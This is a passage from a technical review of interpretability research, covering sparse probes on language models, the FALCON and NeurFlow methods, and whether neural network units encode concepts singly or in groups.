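| Selectivity of mean activation | 0.92 | the average is 24 times as high for Monarchs as for other images |
| Informedness at the best threshold | 0.82 | recall plus the share of other images below the threshold, minus 1 |
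| False alarms at that threshold | over 99% | almost all images above it show something else |

Earlier researchers had counted a unit as an object detector if its precision among the images that activated it most exceeded 0.75. By that standard, this unit is a Monarch detector, but 72 Monarch images did not activate it at all. A stricter test measures the percentage of a class's images that activate a unit more than every image of any other class does. The highest result for any unit was 8%. Gale and colleagues also examined the channels with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three newer networks. On average, images of buses activated these channels more than other images did, but none of the channels met the 0.75 standard.

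Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers. The false-alarm figure makes their case look stronger than it is, because Monarchs make up fewer than two in a thousand images, so even a small error rate on the rest produces far more false alarms than hits. An informedness of 0.82 corresponds to 91% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of Monarchs and other images. Net2Vec's classification scores come from balanced sets like this, so a unit could score high there and still be useless for finding a rare object in a large collection.

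If a unit has low recall for a concept, other units must signal the concept in the images that the unit misses. If it has low precision, it also responds to other things, which may be unrelated concepts or a broader property, such as a colour pattern that many Monarchs share. The unit would be polysemantic only if it responded to unrelated concepts.

The ambiguity argument also gives reason to expect no perfectly selective units in AlexNet, because AlexNet identifies one image at a time. Gale and co-authors, who include Bowers, make this connection themselves. They add that the memory networks with selective letter units were far smaller than AlexNet, and that other researchers have found highly selective units in image generators, which don't have to hold anything in memory.

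### Language models from one unit to hundreds

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues systematically varied the number of units a probe could use. They applied sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to at most k units, to the feed-forward units of seven Pythia models. These are openly available language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The labels covered more than 100 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a text is in French, whether a word is a verb and whether a named person is an athlete.

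In each layer, they first kept the 1,024 units whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the concept. They then fitted a probe, discarded the units with the smallest weights and fitted it again, reducing the number of units k from 256 to 1. They scored the probes on examples outside the training set using F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high.

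In early layers, many single units separated a two-word phrase, such as "social security", almost perfectly from test sequences containing only one of its words. But on a larger body of text, the same units fired for many unrelated phrases. For example, each of three units that responded to "social security" also responded to other inputs, some of which activated it more strongly. The sum of the three units' activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. This is Thorpe's semi-distributed code in a real network, since only the combination of units identifies the phrase. Two-word phrases are good candidates for sharing units because two different ones can't end at the same token.

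Middle layers contained units that each seemed to stand for one concept describing the whole context, such as French text, patent documents or a particular programming language. One unit in the billion-parameter model responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Gurnee and colleagues are careful about calling such units monosemantic, because the French unit also responds to French names in text in other languages, and ordinary samples of text could easily miss a rare second concept.

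At the other extreme, no small set of units distinguished true factual statements from false ones. Accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 units, where it reached 90% in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe detected signs of an unexpected sentence ending rather than falsehood.

Larger models used fewer units per concept on average, but the trend was uneven. Programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated, while parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. A broad concept can appear more spread out in a larger model if its unit splits into more specific ones. For example, a small model might have one unit for words in capitals, while a large model might have separate units for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capitals would then need more units in the large model, although each unit would be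 easier to interpret.

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test similar to the rotation test. In four early layers of the billion-parameter model, the 50 best units detected phrases better than the 50 best directions from a random set. So, as the nonlinearity argument predicts, feed-forward units have an advantage over random directions, even in layers where many of the units are polysemantic.

Newer results are also mixed. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reported that probes could judge whether a sentence is grammatical from about ten selected neurons, or 0.01% of the total. Random subsets of the same size also did fairly well, but the advantage of the selected neurons grew as the subsets got smaller. Many neurons therefore carry information about grammaticality, but a few carry more of it. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) extends sparse probing to learned directions,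 with tests on six image datasets and 113 language tasks. Its new dictionary method came close to the best sparse autoencoders when the probe could use only one or five directions. The comparison was only between dictionaries, so it does not show how they compare with units.

### Checks on the probe

A classifier can always give a new unit a weight of zero, so adding units never makes its best fit to the training data worse. Held-out examples guard against overfitting, but even there more units usually help. A fairer comparison therefore gives the same number of random units to a second probe. Averaged over models and concepts, Gurnee and colleagues obtained these F1 scores:

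| Units in the probe | Units with the largest difference in means | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.832 | 0.573 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.629 |
| 4 | 0.874 | 0.690 |
| 8 | 0.890 | 0.755 |

On average, one well-chosen unit detects a concept better than eight random ones. Going from one unit to eight raises the average score by 0.06 for chosen units and 0.18 for random ones, so Page's caution about the face neurons applies here too. Concepts differ widely, however, and some, such as falsehood, gain far more from additional units.

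A probe may also learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every distinct word a random label, which a probe can predict only by memorising words. They used ELMo, a language model from before Transformers became widespread. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on parts of speech was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores the probe's selectivity, which is unrelated to how many concepts a unit responds to.

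*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe can't get the random labels from the layer itself. In its experiments, a probe that looked selective by another test still scored 74% on the random labels. Researchers have since adapted control tasks to check for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed probes trained on the shuffled labels.

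The choice of classifier can also distort the number of units a concept seems to need. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) paired two classifiers with several rankings of the 768 coordinates in the layer outputs of a multilingual Transformer. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In about half of them, one classifier did better with random or deliberately bad coordinates than the other did with its own top-ranked coordinates. Researchers who use only one classifier therefore can't tell whether a good result comes from the units or the classifier. These coordinates belong to the residual stream, so the result shows a problem with the method but doesn't measure feed-forward units.

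None of these controls shows that the network uses what the probe finds. To test this, Antverg and Belinkov shifted selected coordinates towards their average value for a different grammatical form. Shifting 50 coordinates for Spanish gender changed the model's prediction to the right word in the wrong gender in 37% of cases. The best units for reading a concept were not always the best for changing it. Ranking units by comparing their average activations worked best for changing predictions, but usually did worse than the other rankings for training a probe.

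### Different codes, same curve

Even a well-controlled curve of accuracy against k doesn't identify which code a network uses. Suppose that half of the images show striped fur and that the fur raises the activation of each of several units by 2. Each unit also has independent, normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 1. The average of k units then has a standard deviation of 1/√k, both for images with the fur and for images without it. A probe that places its threshold halfway between the means of these two groups classifies 84% of images correctly with one unit, 92% with two, 98% with four and 99.9% with nine.

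This calculation gives the same curve wherever the other variation comes from. The units could be imperfect copies of a stripe detector, each disturbed by different details of lighting and position, or polysemantic units that each respond to a different mixture of a hundred other concepts. A trained classifier normally gives the same activations whenever it receives the same image, so the "noise" is always a response to something in the input. The two codes differ in whether that something consists of other concepts.

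Gurnee and colleagues describe two further possibilities. A broad concept such as "athlete" may be a collection of narrower ones, with a separate unit for each sport. A concept such as "living female footballer" may combine independent properties that each have their own unit. Both give a low score at k = 1 and a high score at larger k, without any superposition. More detailed recordings can help to separate the explanations:

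| Possible code | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Imperfect copies of one detector | the units are active on the same examples and respond to little else |
| Shared polysemantic units | each unit also responds strongly to unrelated concepts, and these differ between units |
| A collection of narrower concepts | usually only one of the units is active for each example |
| A combination of independent properties | each unit follows its own property even when the others are absent |

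A curve that is already high at k = 1 is also ambiguous. A second copy of a unit adds no information to a sparse probe, so the probe can leave it out and miss redundancy that matters for removing the concept. The labelled data may also lack examples that would show what else the unit responds to. Gurnee and colleagues found a unit with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but across whole documents, titles accounted for less than half of its activations and section headings for the rest.

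## Image sets that activate pairs and groups of units: the FALCON study

Tests with labelled data can only find concepts that someone has labelled. In *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) instead took the images that activate a unit most strongly and searched a huge collection of captions for words that fit them. Using this method, which they called FALCON, they concluded that groups of units are easier to interpret than single units.

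The FALCON study mainly examined the last layer of ResNets, which are convolutional networks that end by averaging each channel over all positions. This turns each image into a vector, with 512 units in a ResNet-18 and 2,048 in a ResNet-50, which the researchers rescale to length 1. Most of the networks learned from ImageNet photographs without labels. SimCLR and DINO, for example, train a network to produce similar vectors for altered copies of the same photograph.

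### From strong activations to words

FALCON describes a unit in five steps:

1. Run the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set through the network and select those that raise the unit's activation above a threshold, α.
2. Use gradients to estimate which region of each image drives the unit, and crop the image to that region. The resulting heat map comes from a method called GradCAM.
3. Find the five captions that fit each crop best in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images with captions. CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into comparable vectors, measures the fit as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
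4. Collect the nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases from these captions, leave out general words such as "photo", and score the rest.
5. Find images that resemble the selected ones but do not activate the unit, extract words from them in the same way, and remove those words from the description.

A word's score for one image is the highest similarity among the captions that contain it, or zero if none of the image's five captions does. Its final score is the average over all selected images. If "shaggy" appears in captions for three of four crops, with best similarities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, its final score is 0.25. The threshold of about 0.08 is lenient, because a word with similarities around 0.35 can qualify even if it appears in captions for fewer than a quarter of the images.

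The images in step 5 are called counterfactual. On these images, the unit's activation is below its average, but the other units respond much as they do to the selected images. The researchers test this similarity by leaving out the unit's own entry and requiring a dot product of at least 0.7 between the image's vector and the average vector of the selected images.

For one unit in a ResNet-18, the highest-scoring words were "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". A komondor is a dog whose coat hangs in long cords. The counterfactual images also produced "white" and "dog", so the final description kept only the other four words. This description is better than the top word alone, but it leaves open whether the unit responds only to dogs. Testing it on photographs of mops, which have similar cords, would help show whether it does.

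### Sorting images by the units they activate

For many units, the selected images had no obvious common theme. In a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, unit 763 responded to fly agaric mushrooms and coral, and unit 1927 responded to rockets and morels, a type of mushroom with a pitted cap. The images that activated both 763 and 1927 showed only morel textures, and those that activated both 763 and 1007 showed coral reefs.

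To find such combinations automatically, Kalibhat and colleagues list all units above α for each image and group images with identical lists. They keep groups with more than 10 images and call a group interpretable if the average CLIP similarity between its images exceeds a cut-off. The paper gives no value for this cut-off, but Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) report in *CoSy* that the original code uses 0.8 and that the code's settings left fewer than 50 explainable units.

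FALCON then describes a group in almost the same way as a single unit. It crops each image to the region where the heat maps of all the group's units overlap, which helps exclude cases where two units respond to different objects in the same photograph. Every unit in the group must have low activation on the counterfactual images, so these images cannot show whether the combination matters. Testing that would require images that activate only some of the units.

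A group can also be a single unit. A large share of the groups the algorithm found contain only one or two units, and the largest contain nine. The images for a one-unit group push only that unit above the threshold. Kalibhat and colleagues don't report how many of the interpretable groups have only one unit, so the group counts don't measure how often a combination of units was necessary.

### What "less than 20%" measures

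Kalibhat and colleagues state in their abstract that single units can explain less than 20% of the representation space. This figure is the share of units whose activations exceed the threshold α on more than 10 images. To make networks comparable, they set α for each network at the mean of all its activations plus 16 standard deviations. All the networks below are ResNet-50s.

| Training method | α | Units above α on more than 10 images | Interpretable groups |
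|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with labels | 0.27 | 0.68% | 91 |
| SwAV | 0.31 | 6.00% | 182 |
| SimSiam | 0.32 | 8.00% | 249 |
| DINO | 0.14 | 16.66% | no exact count given |
| MoCo | 0.34 | 17.70% | 271 |
| SimCLR | 0.34 | 21.92% | 293 |
| BYOL | 0.24 | 25.63% | 281 |

Two of the seven networks are above 20%, and the highest share is almost 40 times the lowest. The threshold is also strict. The squared activations in a vector of length 1 add up to 1, and a unit at 0.34 contributes 0.34², or 11.6%, of that total. In the SimCLR network, at most eight of the 2,048 units can therefore exceed α on any one image. A unit whose activation rises reliably but only moderately whenever striped fur appears would never count. The percentage measures how many units sometimes dominate the vector, not how many represent something people could name.

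Kalibhat and colleagues accept that a unit can pass this test and still be impossible to interpret, as units 763 and 1927 did. They also say that units that pass only at a lower threshold respond to unrelated images, but they support this with examples rather than a count.

FALCON can be tested on units whose meanings are known. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, ran the official FALCON code on the first 100 output units of a ResNet-50 classifier, each of which stands for one ImageNet class by design. FALCON explained 11 of them. Their own method explained 99, by showing the multimodal language model GPT-4V a grid of strongly activating images for each unit and asking what the images had in common. Its answers were often broad (it described the units for three kinds of shark as "sharks"), and FALCON's thresholds were not chosen for output units. Still, FALCON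 found no explanation for 89 units that each have an assigned class, so its failures elsewhere are poor evidence that single units lack a clear meaning.

The threshold also makes it hard to say how much groups add. If a group has more than 10 images, every unit in it exceeds α on those images and so passes the single-unit test at the same α. Grouping can sort a unit's images into more uniform sets, but it cannot add any unit that failed the test. To include more of the layer's units, the researchers would have to lower α, and they say that groups allow a less strict threshold.

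The FALCON study probably used a lower threshold for the group counts, although the paper doesn't say so. In the supervised network, 0.68% of the 2,048 units is about 14. At the stricter threshold, all 91 interpretable groups would have to be different combinations of those 14 units, each with at least 11 images of its own. If the threshold was lower for groups, there is little to learn from comparing the number of groups with the percentage for single units. The paper doesn't report what percentage of units the groups cover.

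### Why joint activation makes images look alike

If two units each exceed the threshold on 1% of the 50,000 images, independently of each other, then each is active on 500 images and both are active on about five. Requiring more than 10 shared images would exclude most such pairs. Requiring identical lists is stricter still, because no third unit may be active. If 400 other units were also independently active on 1% of images, only about 2% of the shared images would have no third unit above the threshold.

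Almost every group that survives must therefore consist of units that are active together far more often than chance would predict. Something in the images activates these units jointly, so we would expect the images to have something in common. The algorithm finds these correlated groups, but several codes could produce them, just as several codes could produce the accuracy curves of probes.

Imperfect copies of one detector are a possible cause. Suppose that 500 of the 50,000 images show striped fur, and that each of two units passes the threshold on 60% of those and on 1% of the rest. If their errors are independent, the sets look like this:

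| Images selected | With striped fur | Without | Share with striped fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit above the threshold | 300 | 495 | 38% |
| Both units above the threshold | 180 | about 5 | 97% |

The joint set has far fewer errors, even though each unit signals only striped fur and its other images are errors. A person would see a jumble of images for each unit and a clear concept for the pair, as in the DINO example.

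Composition would have the same effect, since a unit for red things and a unit for cars would together select red cars. Some of the puzzling units may each respond to one such property. Unit 188 in the DINO network responded to mushrooms and water towers, which both have a wide top on a narrow stalk, though Kalibhat and colleagues present it as a unit without a shared concept. Rockets and morels are both upright columns, and a second unit that responds to texture could separate them. These are guesses from the descriptions, and the researchers could test them with drawings that vary shape and texture separately.

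The remaining possibility, which the example most strongly suggests, is that unit 763 stands for two unrelated things and its partner indicates which one is present. This would be a real case of Thorpe's semi-distributed code. The capacity argument predicts that concepts that share a unit rarely occur together. Rockets and morels fit that prediction, but so would most pairs of ImageNet classes, because each photograph usually has one main subject.

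### A group may simply track a class

The ImageNet validation set has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes, so 11 images, enough to form a group, make up 22% of a class. Some of FALCON's best examples closely match ImageNet classes, including komondor, ambulance, coral reef and gyromitra (a false morel).

The similarity cut-off probably favours such groups. Kopf and colleagues compared photographs with generated images of the same ImageNet class, using the same version of CLIP that FALCON uses for captions, and found an average similarity of at most 0.72. The comparison is rough, because two photographs may be more alike than a photograph and a generated image, but it suggests that images must be at least about as uniform as those of a single class to average above 0.8.

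A class is a concept, so a group of units that tracks a class is meaningful. But any network that separates classes well gives similar vectors to images of the same class, and similar vectors tend to have high values on the same axes, whatever the axes. If the researchers rotated the layer at random and lowered the threshold to suit the new axes, they might again find groups of images from the same class. Network Dissection included a rotation test for single channels, but Kalibhat and colleagues report none for groups. Their result therefore does not show that small sets of units encode concepts in a way that small sets of arbitrary axes do not.

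A single unit can also track a class. *Interpreting Visual Representations and Mitigating their Failures* (Kalibhat, 2024), a dissertation that includes the FALCON study, describes single units in a SimCLR network, trained without labels, that activate strongly for more than 80% of the images in particular classes. One responds to daisies and another to lionfish. The threshold for strong activation is looser here, at four standard deviations above the mean of the image's own vector.

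### The comparison that is missing

Fewer images activate both units in a pair than activate either unit, and a smaller set of the strongest cases is often more uniform. To show that the pair matters, researchers would need to compare its images with an equally small set for one unit. For a pair with 15 joint images, they could compute the same average similarity for the 15 images that most strongly activate unit 763, and for the 15 that most strongly activate unit 1927. If the joint images were still more alike across many pairs, set size alone could not explain the difference. The same threshold α produces sets of different sizes for single units and pairs, although Kalibhat and colleagues use it for both in their examples and call the comparison fair.

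A step in Hoang and colleagues' method is the closest to this control. From the 50 images that activate a unit most strongly, they select the 36 that are most similar to each other according to CLIP, because a polysemantic unit would otherwise produce a mixed set that GPT-4V couldn't summarise. This makes it easier to find one theme without using a second unit, but it isn't a fair control because it selects images for the similarity that the comparison should measure.

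Two smaller features of FALCON's algorithm also favour groups. Each unit has one full set of images but can belong to many groups, and each group is another chance to pass the cut-off. The published pseudocode also averages in each image's similarity to itself, which is always 1. With a cut-off of 0.8, different images in a group of 11 therefore need an average similarity of only 0.78, compared with 0.798 in a set of 100. This small advantage could matter only for groups near the cut-off.

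### What the human raters judged

Kalibhat and colleagues tested the descriptions with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In one study, the workers saw the crops that activated a unit, the counterfactual images, and FALCON's six best words. Three people judged each of 600 words, and a word counted as unrelated if at least two of them marked it unrelated. Of all the words, 84% were relevant, as were 95% of the top-ranked ones.

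The paper also reports that the top five words include 85% of all the words judged relevant (their recall). This is only slightly above chance, because only the six displayed words were counted, and five of them chosen at random would include 83% of the relevant ones on average. The higher precision of the first word is better evidence that the ranking works.

In another study, raters chose the best description for each of 115 features. They chose FALCON's in 86.40% of cases, MILAN's in 13.47% and Network Dissection's in 0.12%. MILAN generates descriptions with a model trained on human annotations. The comparison favours FALCON somewhat, because raters had to find the description that fitted the activating images but not the counterfactual ones, and FALCON had used the same kind of contrast to remove words.

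Kopf and colleagues object to studies in which people judge a description against the images that activate a unit most strongly, because those images may not be typical of what the unit does. They therefore generate new images from each description and measure how often these images activate the unit more than ordinary ImageNet photographs do. For output units of a ResNet-18, the correct class names scored 0.98 and random names 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. FALCON's descriptions of hidden units scored close to chance.

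Kopf and colleagues set FALCON's thresholds to zero in this test to compare methods on randomly chosen units. This forced FALCON to describe units that it would normally reject, so its poor score is weak evidence about the descriptions it would normally give. The score suggests, however, that the rejection step is essential to the method.

None of these studies compares groups with single units. The 86.40% preference is evidence about the wording of descriptions, and it is equally compatible with a network in which every concept has its own unit. A suitable test would show raters image sets of equal size, some selected by one unit and some by a pair, and ask whether the images in each set share a concept, without telling the raters how each set was selected.

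### One unit here, two units there

Some better evidence about groups comes from an experiment in which Kalibhat and colleagues tried to reuse one network's descriptions in another without running FALCON again. They fitted a linear map that predicts a SimCLR network's activations from those of a network trained with MoCo, then looked for the MoCo units with the largest weights for each SimCLR unit.

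Of the seven published examples that start from a single SimCLR unit, only one, for stair railings, leads to a single MoCo unit. Five lead to two units and one leads to three. The komondor unit corresponds to MoCo units 139 and 417, and a pineapple unit to units 139 and 246. In each case, the images that most activated the MoCo units matched the original description.

One would expect this if both networks represent similar concepts along directions that line up with a unit in one network but not in the other. Unit 139 is shared, which suggests that the MoCo network uses a distributed code, or perhaps that it has a unit for rough, repetitive surfaces. But there are only a few examples, and the researchers chose them for display. A linear map can also give large weights to two units because both are noisy copies of the same signal, for the same reason that a probe with two units usually does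 better than a probe with one.

The weighted sums in this map also resemble a later layer's computation more closely than joint thresholds do. A linear classifier on top of a ResNet uses weighted sums, so a unit just below the threshold α contributes almost as much as one just above it. Dividing images into exact groups by which units exceed α can therefore separate two images that the classifier treats nearly alike.

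### From image networks to image–text models

The FALCON study shows that some strongly active units in the last layer of convolutional networks respond to visibly different kinds of images, and that a second unit can sometimes pick out one of those kinds. It does not show that this happens more often than with comparable image sets from one unit, or that the groups encode concepts better than single units.

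Kalibhat and colleagues propose applying FALCON to models that relate images and text as future work. They suggest applying it directly to the image encoder. For the text encoder, they say it is still unclear what would replace the heat map that locates a unit's response in an image.

Transformers pose another difficulty, even if they process only images. A ReLU keeps the final activations of a ResNet from being negative, so a unit can activate strongly only by taking a high positive value. Kalibhat notes that the final vectors of vision Transformers can have strongly negative entries that are also related to particular classes, and that the dissertation's findings about strongly activating units do not directly extend to these models. A rule that selects only values above α would miss the negative entries.

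If the model under study were CLIP itself, the measure of success would also be partly circular. FALCON calls a group interpretable when its images have similar CLIP vectors, and images that activate the same units in CLIP's final layer already have partly similar vectors. A different model or human raters would have to judge whether the images belong together.

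## Tracing groups of units through a network: the NeurFlow study

FALCON sorts images by the units they activate in a single layer, so it cannot show whether the next layer uses those units as a group. To find that out, researchers have to follow the connections from layer to layer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces this work back to Olah and colleagues, who described circuits in the image classifier InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). A circuit is a part of a network whose units and connections together do a recognisable job. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for circuits and built them from groups of units instead of single units.

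NeurFlow traces groups of units because single units are often polysemantic. The paper hypothesizes that one unit doesn't reliably indicate whether a feature is present, and that the network therefore uses groups. Its experiments mostly test the weaker claim that the method finds units that matter.

### What a unit responds to, and what drives it

NeurFlow explains one class at a time. For the class "bee", it takes the images that the network classifies as bees and cuts each into overlapping patches of three sizes: the whole image, half its width and height, and a quarter of its width and height. This gives about 2,500 patches. The concept of a unit a, written V<sub>a</sub>, is the set of 50 patches that activate the unit most.

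Because all the patches come from one class, NeurFlow can miss much of what a unit does. A unit that responds to both rockets and morels would have only morel patches in an analysis of the class "morel". The method can reveal only the different things a unit responds to within one class, such as bees, petals and leaves.

The next step is to find the units in the layer below, closer to the input, that give unit a its concept. Suppose an experimenter sets a group S of those units to zero and again collects the 50 patches that activate a most. Cao and colleagues define the loss as the share of the original patches that are still in the set:

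L(S, a) = (number of patches in both sets) / (number of patches in V<sub>a</sub>)

If 10 of the original 50 remain, the loss is 0.2. The core units of a are the set of at most τ units whose removal gives the lowest loss.

A layer with 2,048 channels has about 4 × 10<sup>39</sup> possible sets of 16, too many to search. NeurFlow instead scores each unit separately and keeps the τ units with the largest absolute scores. The researchers set τ to 16 in most experiments, so the algorithm returns 16 core units even if removing just three of them would change the concept as much as removing all 16.

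### Integrated gradients

The score comes from a method for dividing the credit for a network's output among its inputs. One simple approach uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. This approach fails when the output has levelled off. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 only because of x.

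Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. The credit for input i is:

IG<sub>i</sub> = (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) × the average of ∂F/∂x<sub>i</sub> along the path

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the credit is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The credits always add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

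Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that theirs is the only method with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four new sets of axioms. The choice of method is still partly a matter of convention. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, although setting the second to zero would also bring the output to zero. A method based on Shapley values, from game theory, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective, but it matters in a search for groups, because a ranking by integrated gradients could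 leave out one of two units that the network needs together.

The original method scores inputs such as pixels. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended it to hidden units by measuring how much of the credit flows through each one. Cao and colleagues take a shorter route. They treat the activations of the lower layer as the input, unit a as the output and zero as the baseline. The score of a lower unit s is then:

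T(a, s, V<sub>a</sub>) = the sum, over the patches in V<sub>a</sub> and all positions, of x × (the average gradient of y as x rises from 0 to its actual value)

Here x is an activation of s, y is an activation of a, and the average covers 50 steps. This score matched the effects of removing units better than most other ways of assigning credit did, and about as well as the best of them.

### From patches to groups of units

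Once it has the core units, NeurFlow builds groups and connects them:

1. It describes each of a unit's 50 patches by the average activation of every channel in a layer, then clusters patches with similar descriptions. Cao and colleagues call these clusters semantic groups. The bee network might have one for petals and one for wings.
2. For each semantic group V<sub>a,j</sub>, it computes the score of every core unit s on those patches alone and divides it by the sum of the absolute scores of all core units. This gives the edge weight w(a, s, V<sub>a,j</sub>). If a had only two core units, with scores of 6 and −2, their weights would be 0.75 and −0.25.
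3. It averages the descriptions of the patches in each semantic group and clusters these averages across units. Two units join the same group if each has a semantic group in the same cluster, so a unit with varied patches can belong to several groups.
4. The weight W(G<sub>i</sub>, G<sub>j</sub>) between a lower and a higher group is the sum of the edge weights between their members for the relevant semantic groups.

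The procedure starts at the output unit for the class and works down layer by layer. GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, can then describe what the patches of each group have in common.

The pseudocode for step 1 starts with two clusters and then increases the number, so NeurFlow gives every unit at least two semantic groups, even a unit that responds to a single thing. Having several semantic groups is therefore not evidence that a unit is polysemantic.

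A deeper problem is that NeurFlow defines a group's concept as the union of its members' patches, so a patch can belong to the concept even if it strongly activates only one member. FALCON, by contrast, requires an image to activate every unit in the group. NeurFlow's groups are sets of units with similar patches, which describes several copies of one detector at least as well as it describes units that jointly encode a concept.

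### How well the scores find important units

Cao and colleagues first checked whether the chosen units change a concept more than random ones do. They used ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, both trained on ImageNet. In each layer, they took 50 target units from ten classes, set τ to 10, 30 or 50, and compared each core set with 100 random sets of the same size, for a total of 15,000 comparisons per layer in each network. In every layer, removing the core units changed the target's patches more on average than removing random units did. A few random sets changed the patches more than the core sets, but by negligible margins.

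The NeurFlow paper describes the core sets as near-optimal, but the comparison with random sets doesn't support this, because random sets are too easy to beat. In a layer with 2,048 channels, a random set of ten contains on average only 0.05 of the ten core units. A harder test would swap core units one at a time for the next-best candidates. The appendix compares the core sets with a stronger baseline than random sets, units chosen by the size of their connection weights to the target. NeurFlow's loss was lower by 0.082 in ResNet50, or about four patches out of 50, and by 0.013 in GoogLeNet, or less than one patch.

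The second test measured classification accuracy for 50 random classes. The researchers masked either the core units or all the others, with τ set to 4, 8 or 16. Masking core units always hurt accuracy more than masking the same number of random units. The largest gap was at layer 5a of GoogLeNet, where masking core units reduced accuracy almost to zero and masking random units had little effect. Keeping only the core units preserved accuracy far better than keeping only random ones, though less reliably when τ was small.

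These numbers count core units per target, so a layer's full core set can be much larger than 16. The class output has 16 core units in the layer below, and each of those has 16 of its own. At layer 5a, two steps down, the core set can have up to 256 of the 832 channels. The random control matches the number of units but not how active they are. The score multiplies gradients by activations, so it favours units that respond to the class. Some random units will be inactive on those images, so masking them changes nothing. Random units with similar activations would be a fairer control.

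The same test partly shows whether 16 core units per target are enough. Raising τ to 20 or 24 made little difference in most layers. When the researchers added 50% more units, chosen by another method, ResNet50 barely improved, but GoogLeNet's accuracy rose by 25% at layer 5b. The 16 core units per target had left out something important in that layer, so we can't infer from the size of NeurFlow's groups how many units a concept requires.

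Finally, Cao and colleagues removed random sets of 1 to 50 units and compared the loss with the sum of the units' absolute scores. For single units, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer and close to perfect in several layers of ResNet50, but it fell as the sets grew.

They consider the decline acceptable because they care about small sets, but it is one of the more interesting results in the paper. If the effects of removing units simply added up, sums of scores should predict the effects of removing large sets about as well as single scores predict the effects of removing single units. The decline suggests that the effects don't add up. The units might depend on one another or substitute for one another, but there are more mundane explanations. A sum of absolute scores ignores whether each unit excites or inhibits the target, and no removal can change more than 50 patches.

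### Petals, leaves and bees

Cao and colleagues used NeurFlow to study photographs that ResNet50 wrongly classifies as bees. Earlier researchers had generated captions for such photographs and found that flower petals came up often. This was only a correlation, so Cao and colleagues wanted to know whether petals caused the errors. In the network's last block, layer4.2, they found three groups of units for the bee class, which they interpreted as pink petals, green background and bees. Most of the wrongly classified images scored high for petals and green background.

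When Cao and colleagues masked all the units in the petal or green-background group, the network no longer predicted "bee". Masking random units had a negligible effect. They also identified the images whose "bee" output fell most when they masked each group, and these showed the corresponding feature. This is good evidence that the errors depend on units that respond to petals and greenery. The researchers report consistent results for other layers and classes.

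The effect of masking a group in layer4.2 is poor evidence that the network uses these units as a group. Only the averaging step and one weighted sum per class follow this block, so masking a group lowers the "bee" output by exactly the sum of the effects of masking each member alone. The classifier adds up all 2,048 channels, and only the researchers' clustering separates the petal group from the rest.

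The network's answer can still change abruptly. Suppose three petal units add 3, 2 and 1 to the "bee" output, which is 4 ahead of the output for the next class, and masking them does not affect that next class. Masking any one unit leaves "bee" ahead, but masking all three puts it behind. Someone who looked only at the final answer would conclude that the units matter only as a group, although each contributes separately.

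### Either unit, or both

Between earlier layers, where ReLUs intervene, a real joint code is possible. To recognise one, researchers have to distinguish it from redundancy, and neither integrated gradients nor the masking of whole groups can do that. Consider two units with activations x<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>2</sub> = 1 and three ways in which a unit in the next layer might combine them:

| How the next unit combines them | Normal output | One unit removed | Both removed | Integrated gradient of each |
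|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: min(1, x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each adds half: (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both are needed: ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In all three cases, NeurFlow would give the two units the same scores, and masking or retaining the pair would give the same results. Only removing a single unit shows which case it is.

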